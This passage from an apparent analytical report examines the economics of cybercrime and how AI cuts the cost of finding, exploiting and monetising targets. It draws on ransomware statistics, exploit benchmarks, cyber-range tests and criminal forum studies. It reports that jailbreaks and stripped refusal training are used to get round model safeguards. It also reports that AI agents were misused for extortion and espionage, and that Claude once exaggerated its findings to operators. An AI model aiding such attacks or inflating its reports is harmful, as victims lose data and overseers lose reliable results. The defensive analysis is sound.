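The average payment varies widely from quarter to quarter because a few very large payments can dominate it. In the second quarter of 2026, the average nearly tripled while the median halved.

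With an average payment of about $1 million and one victim in five paying, attackers made about $200,000 per case on average in the third quarter. A gang could have spent $20,000 on every attempted break-in and still made a profit if one attempt in eight succeeded. The $200,000 figure is too high for ransomware in general, since companies are more likely to hire a negotiator when the attack is serious. A cruder estimate is about $70,000 per victim, which is Chainalysis's $820 million divided by about 11,000, roughly the number of victims gangs were naming per year in late 2026. Either amount would pay for weeks of skilled work. The Storm spammers earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, too little to pay for even a second of such work.

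Other sources differ on how many victims pay, partly because they count different victims. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, found that 48% of organisations paid after attackers encrypted their data. Coveware also counts organisations whose data the attackers stole but did not encrypt. These can keep operating, and only 15% of them paid in the second quarter of 2026. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of the security company GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year. The lower figure represents about six of 29 clients, so a few different decisions would have changed it considerably.

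Chainalysis's much larger set of payments shows the same trend. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimate that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, and by 2025 the figure had fallen to 28%. Yet the gangs' total income fell only about 8%, from $892 million in 2024 to $820 million in 2025, and Chainalysis expects to revise the later figure upwards as it identifies more payments. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 over the same period, as more gangs went after larger victims. A low payment rate is therefore poor evidence that an attack has stopped being worthwhile.

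Falling payment rates haven't discouraged new ransomware gangs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 and a growing number of active gangs. Some of the increase in victims may not reflect more attacks. Counts like this usually come from websites where gangs name the victims who haven't paid, so the number rises when fewer victims pay, even if the gangs attack no more often.

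### Which organisations the gangs choose

In the second quarter of 2026, the median victim in Coveware's cases had 750 employees. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that 75.8% of victims had between 11 and 10,000 employees and 19.2% had more. Companies with more than 10,000 employees are a tiny fraction of all companies but about a fifth of these cases, so each one runs a far higher risk than a typical small firm, even though most victims are smaller.

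A company's size also affects the kind of attack it faces. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes one criminal business that attacks medium-sized companies in bulk and another that spends heavily on getting into a few large enterprises. Akira, a gang in the bulk business, used one vulnerability to attack record numbers of companies in July and August 2025. Its attacks cost little and its demands were fairly low, but a higher than average share of its victims paid. Coveware found the same division in 2026, with small and medium-sized firms more exposed to attacks through unpatched software and large ones to criminals who impersonate staff.

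The first business is close to what the model predicts for scalable attacks. The gang doesn't care which companies it gets, and a company that installs updates promptly will avoid much of the danger. However, the work after the break-in is less automatic than it used to be. In 76% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, the attackers moved from one machine to another inside the victim's network, usually with the same tools that administrators use. A company can therefore be broken into opportunistically and then face a person studying its systems.

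The Silent Ransom Group, which steals data and threatens to publish it, works in the second way and concentrates on law firms. Its members find partners' email addresses, direct phone numbers and practice areas on a firm's website, then call a partner while posing as the IT department. Some have walked into law offices dressed as technicians and copied files from the computers. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the 100 largest American law firms.

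In 2010 hardly any target was worth this much effort. Law firms are worth it because nearly all of them hold confidential files that their clients would hate to see published, so the density of viable targets among them is very high. Suppose an attack is profitable if one attempt in 20 succeeds, and one large law firm in five is viable. The gang can then make money by attacking every large law firm. It needs only a list of firms, whereas Herley's attacker struggled to pick out one viable target in 10,000.

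Gangs will also pay insiders. According to Veeam, a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through his work computer, then raised the offer to 25%. The gang pays only if the attack succeeds, so even a gang with little money can make such an offer.

### How long a safe assumption lasts

A company with good backups could reasonably feel fairly safe from ransomware when gangs only encrypted data. Gangs then began stealing data too and threatening to publish it, and backups don't help against that threat.

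Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes five campaigns that used the most ambitious version of this idea. A gang called CL0P would obtain a zero-day (a way to exploit a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in a product that many companies used to store or transfer files. It would then steal data from as many of those companies as it could and demand a ransom from each.

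In early 2021, the CL0P gang breached more than 100 organisations through a product made by Accellion. The exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that about 25% of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions of dollars. In March 2023, CL0P attacked roughly 100 to 150 victims through another product, and about 20% of them paid.

A few months later the gang exploited MOVEit, a file transfer program, and reached between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations. Only about 2.5% paid, a much lower rate than in the earlier campaigns. But the gang had attacked many more organisations, so that still comes to between 50 and 75 payments, probably more than either earlier campaign produced. In 2024 it attacked several hundred organisations through a product called Cleo, and Coveware recorded no payments.

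Few victims responded to the last campaign, in 2025, even though it should have worked better than the earlier ones. The gang used Oracle's business software, which held sensitive data, and most victims couldn't work out what had been taken. But companies had learned that paying didn't release them from their legal duty to report the theft, and that criminals often kept the data anyway. These figures come from Coveware's own cases, so some victims may have paid without its knowledge, but a fall from 25% to almost zero is too large to be due to chance in sampling.

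The CL0P campaigns support Herley's view that attackers depend on getting paid, since the gang could still break into hundreds of companies after its income had collapsed. They also show that defenders can react too late, because mass data theft was very profitable on its first use and victims took about three years to stop paying. A company that waited for evidence of that profit would have had it only after the Accellion victims had lost their data.

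Coveware now expects some gangs to go back to encryption, which puts more pressure on victims to pay. Veeam advises companies to review their plans for responding to extortion at least every quarter, because an annual review will be out of date. Hinton reports that GuidePoint also wants companies to re-examine any risk model that relies on how much effort an attack takes.

The general parts of the profit model have held up well. Mass attacks earn little per target, attackers reuse what works, and difficulty in collecting money prevents crime. But the list of things criminals supposedly couldn't turn into money has proved wrong. An organisation that leaves an attack out of its threat model because it seems too hard to turn into money should record the obstacle it is relying on, such as a bank's power to reverse a payment, and check regularly that the obstacle still exists.

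An organisation that deploys an AI agent should ask both whether a thief could sell the data the agent can reach and what the organisation itself would pay to get that data back or keep it private. A support agent's archive of customer complaints may have no market value, but the company that owns it might pay a great deal to stop its customers from reading it.

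## How AI changes the cost of choosing and attacking a target

Most of the $500 that the invoice fraudster spent on each firm paid for human labour. Somebody had to find promising firms, research them, find a weakness, exploit it and get the money out. AI has made some of these stages far cheaper and left others nearly as expensive as before, so an organisation updating its estimate has to look at each stage separately.

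### Why attacks may become both broad and deep

Carlini and colleagues made the general case in May 2025. They argue that language models can remove the trade-off between effort and reach, and they start from a simple equation:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit

An attacker pays for an exploit, a working way to use a vulnerability, before he earns anything from it. He needs many victims to recover that cost, and studying them individually would cost too much. He also avoids software that few people use, because a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but it isn't 1,000 times easier.

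A language model can improve every term in the equation for the attacker. It can raise the profit per victim by tailoring each ransom demand, and it can search obscure programs for flaws cheaply enough that a few thousand users might justify the expense. Its mistakes do less harm here than in most jobs. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value.

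States have less to gain from AI. A state that wants to attack a particular target can already pay for experts, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that the models of early 2025 would help such a state much.

### Researching a victim

Their largest experiment measured the research a thief does after a break-in to learn what the stolen files are worth. They searched half a million emails from 150 Enron employees for passwords. An older tool, of the kind companies use to stop secrets leaving their networks, found slightly more than 300 passwords for about $1.50. Its precision was just below 70%, so about three in ten of its finds were wrong. A language model found more than 600 at a precision above 95%, but it cost $60 to $100.

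Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was worth the extra cost if the thief valued a password at more than 40 cents. They warned that people email passwords much less often now than Enron's staff did, so the comparison between the tools is more useful than the counts.

The model's advantage over the older tool was larger in languages other than English. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English. The model's count changed by no more than 6% in any language they tried. A firm that keeps its records in a language few criminals read has probably had some protection as a result, but it should stop relying on that protection.

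Finding the executive's affair was more expensive. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, could do it reliably. Running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars for each secret found, although this was only about $20 or $30 per employee. Searching a million images from the web gave an even worse return. It cost roughly $10,000, at about a cent per image, and found 12 pictures with real financial information. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were still too expensive to run widely but would become profitable as prices fell. They noted that GPT-4o mini was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

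Attackers research a target before a break-in mainly to make a message convincing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an early cost-benefit analysis, could only assume that attackers would one day gather personal information automatically at negligible cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) later reported a controlled trial on human subjects that randomly varied whether AI wrote the phishing email and how much human time went into it. A human expert took 30 minutes per email, while a person checking the AI's work took one minute, and the model cost four cents per email. AI was more profitable than human work in every comparison. Full automation was also more profitable than automation with a human check, so skilled labour, which had previously added to the attacker's profit, now reduced it.

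Half an hour of work at the minimum wage Herley used for his comparison costs about $3.60, or 90 times as much as the four-cent email. But four cents would still have been far too much for the Storm spammers, who could have gained less than three thousandths of a cent per email by personalising their messages. Cheap personalisation matters for crimes with large payoffs. A fraudster who stands to make $10,000 from a false invoice breaks even if one in 250,000 four-cent emails succeeds.

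### Searching for weaknesses

Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI makes obscure software worth attacking, using 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read their code for $270 and reported 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. In one case the developer had let a web domain lapse, so an attacker could have bought it and used the flaw immediately.

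That comes to $90 per serious flaw, not counting the hours of checking. Companies with millions of users paid researchers an average of $501 for reports of the same type of flaw, and a way into an extension with a few hundred users is worth much less to a criminal. Carlini and colleagues therefore thought the attack was highly unlikely to be profitable.

An automated search for flaws in smart contracts has covered its costs in simulation. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on these contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. Anyone can read the code of many of these contracts, and a person who finds a flaw can often take the money directly. In October 2025, the researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5 against copies of 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. Checking them all cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. The agent found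 two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, leaving an average profit of $109 per flaw.

These results supply the values for the targeting condition. The average gain was $1,847 and each attempt cost $1.22, so T was about 1/1,500. Two of the 2,849 contracts were viable, so d was about 1/1,425. T/d was therefore just under 1, which means an attacker could try every contract on the list, without further selection, and make a small profit. Missing either flaw would have turned that profit into a loss.

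The researchers had also chosen their targets before the agent started. They began with 9.4 million contracts and kept only those that passed some simple filters, such as having at least $1,000 in funds available to trade. Checking all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. Finding targets was the cheapest part of the exercise. It needed no AI because blockchains make public how much money is at stake, whereas few firms publish anything as useful to an attacker.

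Costs have continued to fall. Xiao, Killian and colleagues found that the median number of tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge) needed for a successful exploit dropped by 70% across four generations of Claude models. Cost also depends on the software around the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares agents on ten vulnerability-discovery tasks. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one agent solved all ten for $8.58 and another solved five for $49.34, so the cost per success differed by a factor of 11.

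Later smart-contract results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds. Among recent Anthropic models, the amount taken had been doubling every 0.7 months. The test leaves out most of the cost of searching for targets, because real attackers don't start with a list of contracts known to be exploitable. The totals also depend heavily on a few high-value contracts. In the earlier benchmark, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

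Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much harder discovery that cost about $100,000. Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model took about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so a thief would have earned nothing from the discovery.

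A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), says the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack extends well-known tools in a way nobody had before, and the post describes such problems as especially suitable for AI. The $100,000 paid for a search that succeeded, and an attacker would also have to budget for searches that fail. Even so, criminals already spend on this scale, as CL0P reportedly did on its exploit for the Accellion attacks.

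### Turning a weakness into a working attack

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good at finding new vulnerabilities in popular software. They also couldn't get their model to build working attacks that proved the extension flaws were real. Models can now build working attacks on some of the most widely used software.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws for which a fix already exists. When a company releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then attack machines that haven't installed the update. This used to be slow, specialised work. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

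The researchers gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but not its source code. The model triggered 18 of the flaws they repaired for about $2,200. It then built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model tested built a complete exploit. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use these exploits, and would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

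Even with those limits, the result weakens criminals' main reason for reusing old exploits, which was that new ones took a lot of work to build. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and used one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to take full control of the machine. An organisation that delays updates because of such ratings is assuming that exploits are still as hard to build as they used to be for people.

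Attacking an easier target costs a few dollars. *Mako* (2026) reports that an automated system solved 104 web-exploitation exercises for $478.99, or $4.61 each. The exercises are practice targets with known flaws, so this figure isn't an estimate of the cost of breaking into a well-maintained website.

Attacking a whole network takes many steps, and a model can get stuck at any of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In a range called The Last Ones, an attacker who already has some access must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

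Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, argued that a human expert would still be cheaper than AI. He estimated that each AI attempt cost about $880, or roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success. An expert at British rates would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for the 14 hours that AISI then thought the job would take.

Bowley's conclusion soon stopped holding. The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts. At his estimate of $880 per attempt, that is about $1,470 per success. AISI also raised its estimate of the human time to about 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at his rates. He extrapolated the $880 from an older model's costs, and it could be well off, but on these estimates the model is now cheaper by a fair margin. A criminal would also find it much easier to run a hundred copies of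 a model at once than to hire a hundred experts.

Cheaper models that anyone can download and run are only months behind the leading closed models, which are available only through their developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Once a model is public, its developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Within a year, any criminal may be able to get prices that are available only to closely monitored customers today.

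The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company because they have no active defenders and, as AISI notes, don't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. The results therefore apply best to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Many of the companies that ransomware gangs attack in bulk have small, poorly defended networks.

The work that follows a break-in can be cheaper still. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model ran the attack inside one victim's computer. The model surveyed the machine and picked out sensitive files. It then encrypted, stole or destroyed them and wrote a ransom note that referred to what it had found. A complete run cost about $0.70. The researchers expect such savings to make it profitable to attack victims who were previously not worth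 a criminal's time.

The 70-cent figure excludes much of what a real gang does. The prototype started on an already infected machine and did not evade security software. It did not spread to other machines, although attackers did so in most of Coveware's recent cases, and it stopped before any negotiation or payment.

### Getting the money out

AI has helped thieves least at this last stage. In one test, Carlini and colleagues gave a model control of a logged-in session on a bank's website and told it to send $500 to a particular account. The model worked through the menus and forms for about $3. But the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients by a second method, so a thief would have failed at that point.

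Attacks on trading agents can do far more harm than they earn the attacker. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), one false news item caused AI agents to make unwanted trades worth about $16,000 per agent. Writing the item with a language model cost less than a cent, and reaching more agents on the same news feed cost nothing extra. Yet an attacker who traded ahead of the agents would have made only about $10 per agent, less than 0.1% of the value of the unwanted trades. To make $10,000, the attacker would need a thousand agents on the same feed.

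The $10 is a poor measure of the danger to the agents' owners, who can lose much more than the attacker gains. An attacker who wanted to hurt a trading firm, or who had enough capital to profit from the trades in some other way, might find the attack well worth a cent.

A model that reads stolen files can help a ransomware gang decide how much to demand, but someone still has to launder the payment. None of these experiments reduced the cost of hiring money mules or the chance that a bank will reverse a transfer. Attacks on smart contracts are the exception, because the thief takes currency that can be moved immediately.

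### Reworking the fraudster's sums

The invoice fraudster gains $10,000 from each success, and one firm in 10,000 is viable, so a firm chosen at random is worth $1 to him on average. When each attempt cost $500, T/d was 500. If AI reduces the cost to $5, T falls to 1/2,000 and T/d to 5, so he can choose targets using a sign less accurate than doctors' decisions to remove an appendix. At $1, T/d is 1 and he breaks even by attacking every firm, and at any lower cost he profits by doing so.

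A fraudster who chooses targets will do better than that. The last three columns of this table show the results for a million firms under Herley's earlier assumptions, including a score that is right 95% of the time.

| Cost per attempt | T/d | Result of attacking every firm | Firms attacked if he chooses | Viable firms among them | Profit if he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 500 | −$499 million | about 70 | 6 or 7 | about $34,000 |
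| $5 | 5 | −$4 million | about 32,000 | 68 | about $520,000 |
| $1 | 1 | break-even | about 122,000 | 88 | about $755,000 |

When the cost of an attack falls from $500 to $5, the number of firms attacked rises more than 400-fold, though the fraudster is no better at choosing targets. Nearly all the additional attacks fail. But a viable firm's risk of being attacked rises from about 7% to 68%, so it can no longer count on being spared because attacks are too expensive.

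The lower prices are plausible for some attacks. A smart-contract check cost $1.22 and a web exercise cost $4.61, but neither figure covers a complete fraud against a firm. The fraudster may also have to pay for an exploit before starting, but can spread that cost over every attempt. If the exploit cost as much to discover as the HAWK attack, it would add ten cents per attempt for a fraudster who tried a million firms once each.

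### Choosing better is a separate effect

AI could also help the fraudster choose firms better, even if each attack still cost $500. Suppose a viable firm now outscores a non-viable one 99% of the time. He would attack about 245 firms, 40 of them viable, and his profit would rise from about $34,000 to $300,000. If a model could score each firm for four cents, scoring the whole population would cost $40,000, which he could easily afford.

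The two effects would look different to a defender. Cheaper attempts lead to many attacks, mostly on the wrong firms, so even firms that no thief could profit from will see them in their logs. Better selection leads to few attacks, but a much larger share of them reach firms where they will work. An organisation that tracks only the number of attacks would notice the first change but could miss the second.

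There is much less evidence that AI improves target selection than that it makes attempts cheaper. A model can read a million company websites, but some of what makes a firm a viable target isn't on its website, such as whether its bank would stop the payment. Herley's objection that attackers have too few past victims to learn from still applies, though cheap attempts could eventually supply more. A fraudster who succeeds against 68 of 32,000 firms learns more from those successes than one who succeeds against six of 70.

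Defenders can make it harder to choose targets by using honeypots, which are decoy systems that look vulnerable. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) models an attacker with a fixed budget who faces a mixture of real and decoy machines. The attacker can spend money on gathering evidence about a machine or on attacking it, and anything spent on a decoy can't be spent on a real machine. In Herley's terms, a good decoy raises the false positive rate. Decoys become somewhat less effective as attempts get cheaper, because an attacker who spends $1 on a decoy loses little.

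### How far cash-out and competition limit the gains

The cost of cashing out lowers the gain from each success. If money mules and reversed payments take half of the fraudster's $10,000, a random firm is worth 50 cents to him on average, and attacking every firm at $1 an attempt loses money again. The number of mules may matter more than their price. A fraudster who can arrange only 20 transfers can rob only 20 of the 88 firms he breaks into, so AI would help him choose better victims but not rob more of them. These limits offer an organisation some reassurance if a thief would need a bank transfer to profit from its agent, but much less if he could demand a ransom.

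Competition also reduces profits. If ten fraudsters use the same models to find the same 100 firms, and only the first to reach each firm gets paid, their average gain per viable firm falls to $1,000. The break-even cost per target of attacking everyone then falls from $1 to ten cents. In the smart-contract study, an unconnected attacker took about $1,000 using one of the two flaws the agent discovered, four days after the agent found it. A criminal who had waited a week to use the agent's discovery would have been too late to take that money.

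But competition among attackers protects victims only if it drives some attackers out. Until then, a firm that is a viable target faces ten fraudsters instead of one, and it matters little to the firm that nine of them are losing money.

### Whether cheaper defence cancels out cheaper attack

Defenders can buy the same models, and they have a large cost advantage. The attacker in the smart-contract study had to check about 1,400 contracts to find each flaw, which cost $1,738. A contract's owner has to check only that contract, for $1.22. If every owner did this before release, an attacker with the same model would find little.

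Many owners won't fix flaws in their software. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem. Xiao, Killian and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other. Little-used software often has no maintainer, so cheap defence may help least where AI has newly made attacks worthwhile.

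Organisations with staff to do the work can benefit from AI now. AISI used AI models to look for set-up mistakes in its own cloud systems and fixed what it found, though the methods that took more human effort gave more useful results. Paying for that effort is a general problem for defenders. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the use of language models in security operations centres, the teams that investigate a company's security alerts. It includes the time staff spend checking the model's output and finds that most configurations lose money at current prices. An attacker doesn't pay for much checking, because he can try the exploit and see whether it works.

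Good design can remove other costs. *BlueSTAR* (2026) estimates that having a model read every event on a monitored network, at 167 events per second, would cost a defender from $1.1 million a year with a small model to $37 million with Claude Opus 4.7. If the model instead reads a short summary once a minute, Opus would cost about $2,000 a year, but it couldn't react to an attack that the summary omits.

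Some defences are slow for reasons that have little to do with the price of AI. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues point out that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. A company can shorten this delay, but then has less time to discover that an update breaks something.

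The most optimistic argument for defence is mathematical. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a system with n independent defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability p. One attack gets through them all with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

When L and pⁿ are small, this is roughly N × pⁿ. If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten defences keep the chance of a breach at about one in 1,000 against five attacks. Keeping it there against a million attacks, 200,000 times as many, takes about 25 defences, only 15 more.

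Attackers who learn from failure weaken this protection. If an attacker can work on one defence at a time, and each stays broken once beaten, Lohn puts the expected number of failed attempts at n(1 − p)/p, where n is the number of defences and p is the chance that each one fails on a given attempt. With two defences that each fail 2% of the time, that is 98 failed attempts, compared with an average of about 2,500 attempts without learning. The defender then has to catch the attacker while he is still trying. In one of Lohn's examples, 15 defences each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million.

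These results depend on the defences failing independently, and an AI agent's defences often may not. If an email assistant has three filters that all use language models to detect malicious instructions, wording that gets past one may well get past the others, so the three together may be little better than one. A filter, a list of permitted recipients and a person who approves payments have much less in common. Each of these also slows the assistant down or limits what it can do, and cheaper AI doesn't change that.

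## How far criminals and states have automated their attacks

Criminals' conversations suggest that few of them had gained much from AI by the end of 2025. Investigators have since described several attacks in which AI did much of the work, but nobody has a reliable count.

### What criminals told each other

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They used AI-related terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding", which means getting AI to write software from plain descriptions. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

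The researchers drew 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, half of them spread across topics, and had a language model pick the other 2,603 for their relevance to vibe coding. The model's selection made criminals seem busy building tools with AI. But those threads made up less than 3% of the total, and other uses were far more common in the random sample. Judging criminals' use of AI from striking examples risks the same mistake.

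Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a name from a science fiction series, AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and one person can buy and run them. In "vibercrime", coding assistants let more people take up cybercrime and make existing criminals somewhat faster, but criminal businesses change little. They concluded that even vibercrime might overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

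Criminals mostly used AI in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt. They filled websites with generated text to collect advertising money, produced cheap ebooks, and ran fake romantic profiles. Some brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still needed hours of copying and editing. Coding assistants mainly helped people who could already program, and saved them from searching the web for error messages. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

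Forum members also often discussed "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safety restrictions and suited to crime, but few described doing anything useful with one. When the apparent developers of a well-known service withdrew it, they admitted that it ran on a freely available model and did nothing an unrestricted ChatGPT couldn't do.

### Why adoption was slow

A lack of programming skill rarely held these criminals back. A beginner can buy a ready-made script, or get one free once it has become less effective, and a working script is more useful to him than AI-written code he can't check. The harder parts of the business are administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. AI agents might help with those, but Hughes and colleagues found no market for agents that run botnets or move money.

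Criminals also find it harder than ordinary companies do to develop new technology. They have no outside investors to pay for failed experiments, and competitors and the police can ruin a promising business at any time.

AI developers' safety measures also made AI harder for criminals to use. After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) often stopped working within days. A determined person could find another, but it was hard to build a large business on a method that might soon fail. Hughes and colleagues regard this as good evidence that the restrictions worked. Criminals can avoid the restrictions by running a downloadable model, and forum members did, but in 2025 they found such models slow and much less capable. This is now less of an obstacle, because the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by only a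 few months.

Some schemes also became less profitable as more people automated them. Romance scammers reported that potential victims had grown suspicious of automated messages and that others had turned to chatbots for company.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses closed gangs and intelligence agencies. It also ends before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. Successful criminals may also have kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI tools had worked well, someone would have sold them or written guides to them, as happened with earlier techniques. That is a good argument about ordinary forum members, but it is much weaker for a ransomware gang, which can earn more by using a good tool than by selling it.

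### What criminals sell each other now

The trade in AI services has grown in 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who offer cheap access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared or brokered accounts, and others who advertise realistic voice bots for telephone fraud. Since January, more criminals have also advertised for specialists to use AI on their behalf, so an attacker who lacks that expertise can try to hire it.

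In March 2026, a seller with a good reputation announced Leak Bazaar, a marketplace meant to make stolen data easier to sell. It supposedly uses machine learning to discard worthless files and sort the rest into portions that buyers might want. If it works, it could make money from archives that thieves would once have abandoned. Sophos had not checked whether it or any of the other tools did what their sellers promised.

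Sellers of dark AI services have reason to exaggerate. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Trellix found a service called APEX AI, which takes a target's web address and returns a step-by-step plan for a ransomware attack. A Trellix researcher said a beginner could now carry out such an attack with a single prompt, but someone still has to carry out the plan against a network that may not match it. Earlier dark AI services made similar promises. Some forum members are also sceptical, while others worry that AI will take their work writing malware.

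### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Working from the criminal's standing instructions, Claude helped to break in, selected which files to take, and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion three months earlier.

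In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

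Hughes and colleagues point out that the group used AI to run common open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that stresses how often the attacks failed. Even so, the case suggests that AI could help states attack more targets, not just difficult ones. A state has a limited number of skilled hackers, but if AI does most of the work, the state can also attack organisations that were never worth a hacker's time.

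In a case from May 2026, AI helped at a different stage. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), an attacker inside a customer's network ran about a dozen AI agents that wrote malware and tested it against three security products, each on its own virtual machine. The agents recorded every result and used it to improve the next version. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and the operator later used their work to steal data and deploy ransomware. The techniques weren't new, but the attacker could adapt by testing against the victim's likely defences as often as they liked.

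Other attackers have given AI more of the break-in. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) covers a threat that the security company NCC Group calls Jadepuffer. Unlike the 70-cent laboratory prototype, it can move through a network. It can also steal passwords, copy data and encrypt systems without a person directing each step, and it tries another approach when something fails. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a November 2026 investigation by the security company Bitdefender into ransomware operated partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent, the first such case Bitdefender had investigated.

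Attackers' widest use of automation so far involves ARTEX, a free tool in which a language model runs penetration tests, which try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert about criminals who have used ARTEX since at least August 2026. Some gained privileged (administrator-level) access less than three hours after they began attacking a target. The FBI believes that people with minimal technical skill can use ARTEX to attack many organisations at once.

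In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The alert's figure for the second campaign covers attempts, so the number of customers they got into may be far smaller.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October 2026, but copies and a paid version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. That number is a poor estimate of how many criminals use ARTEX, because security testers might run some of the panels and careful criminals would hide theirs.

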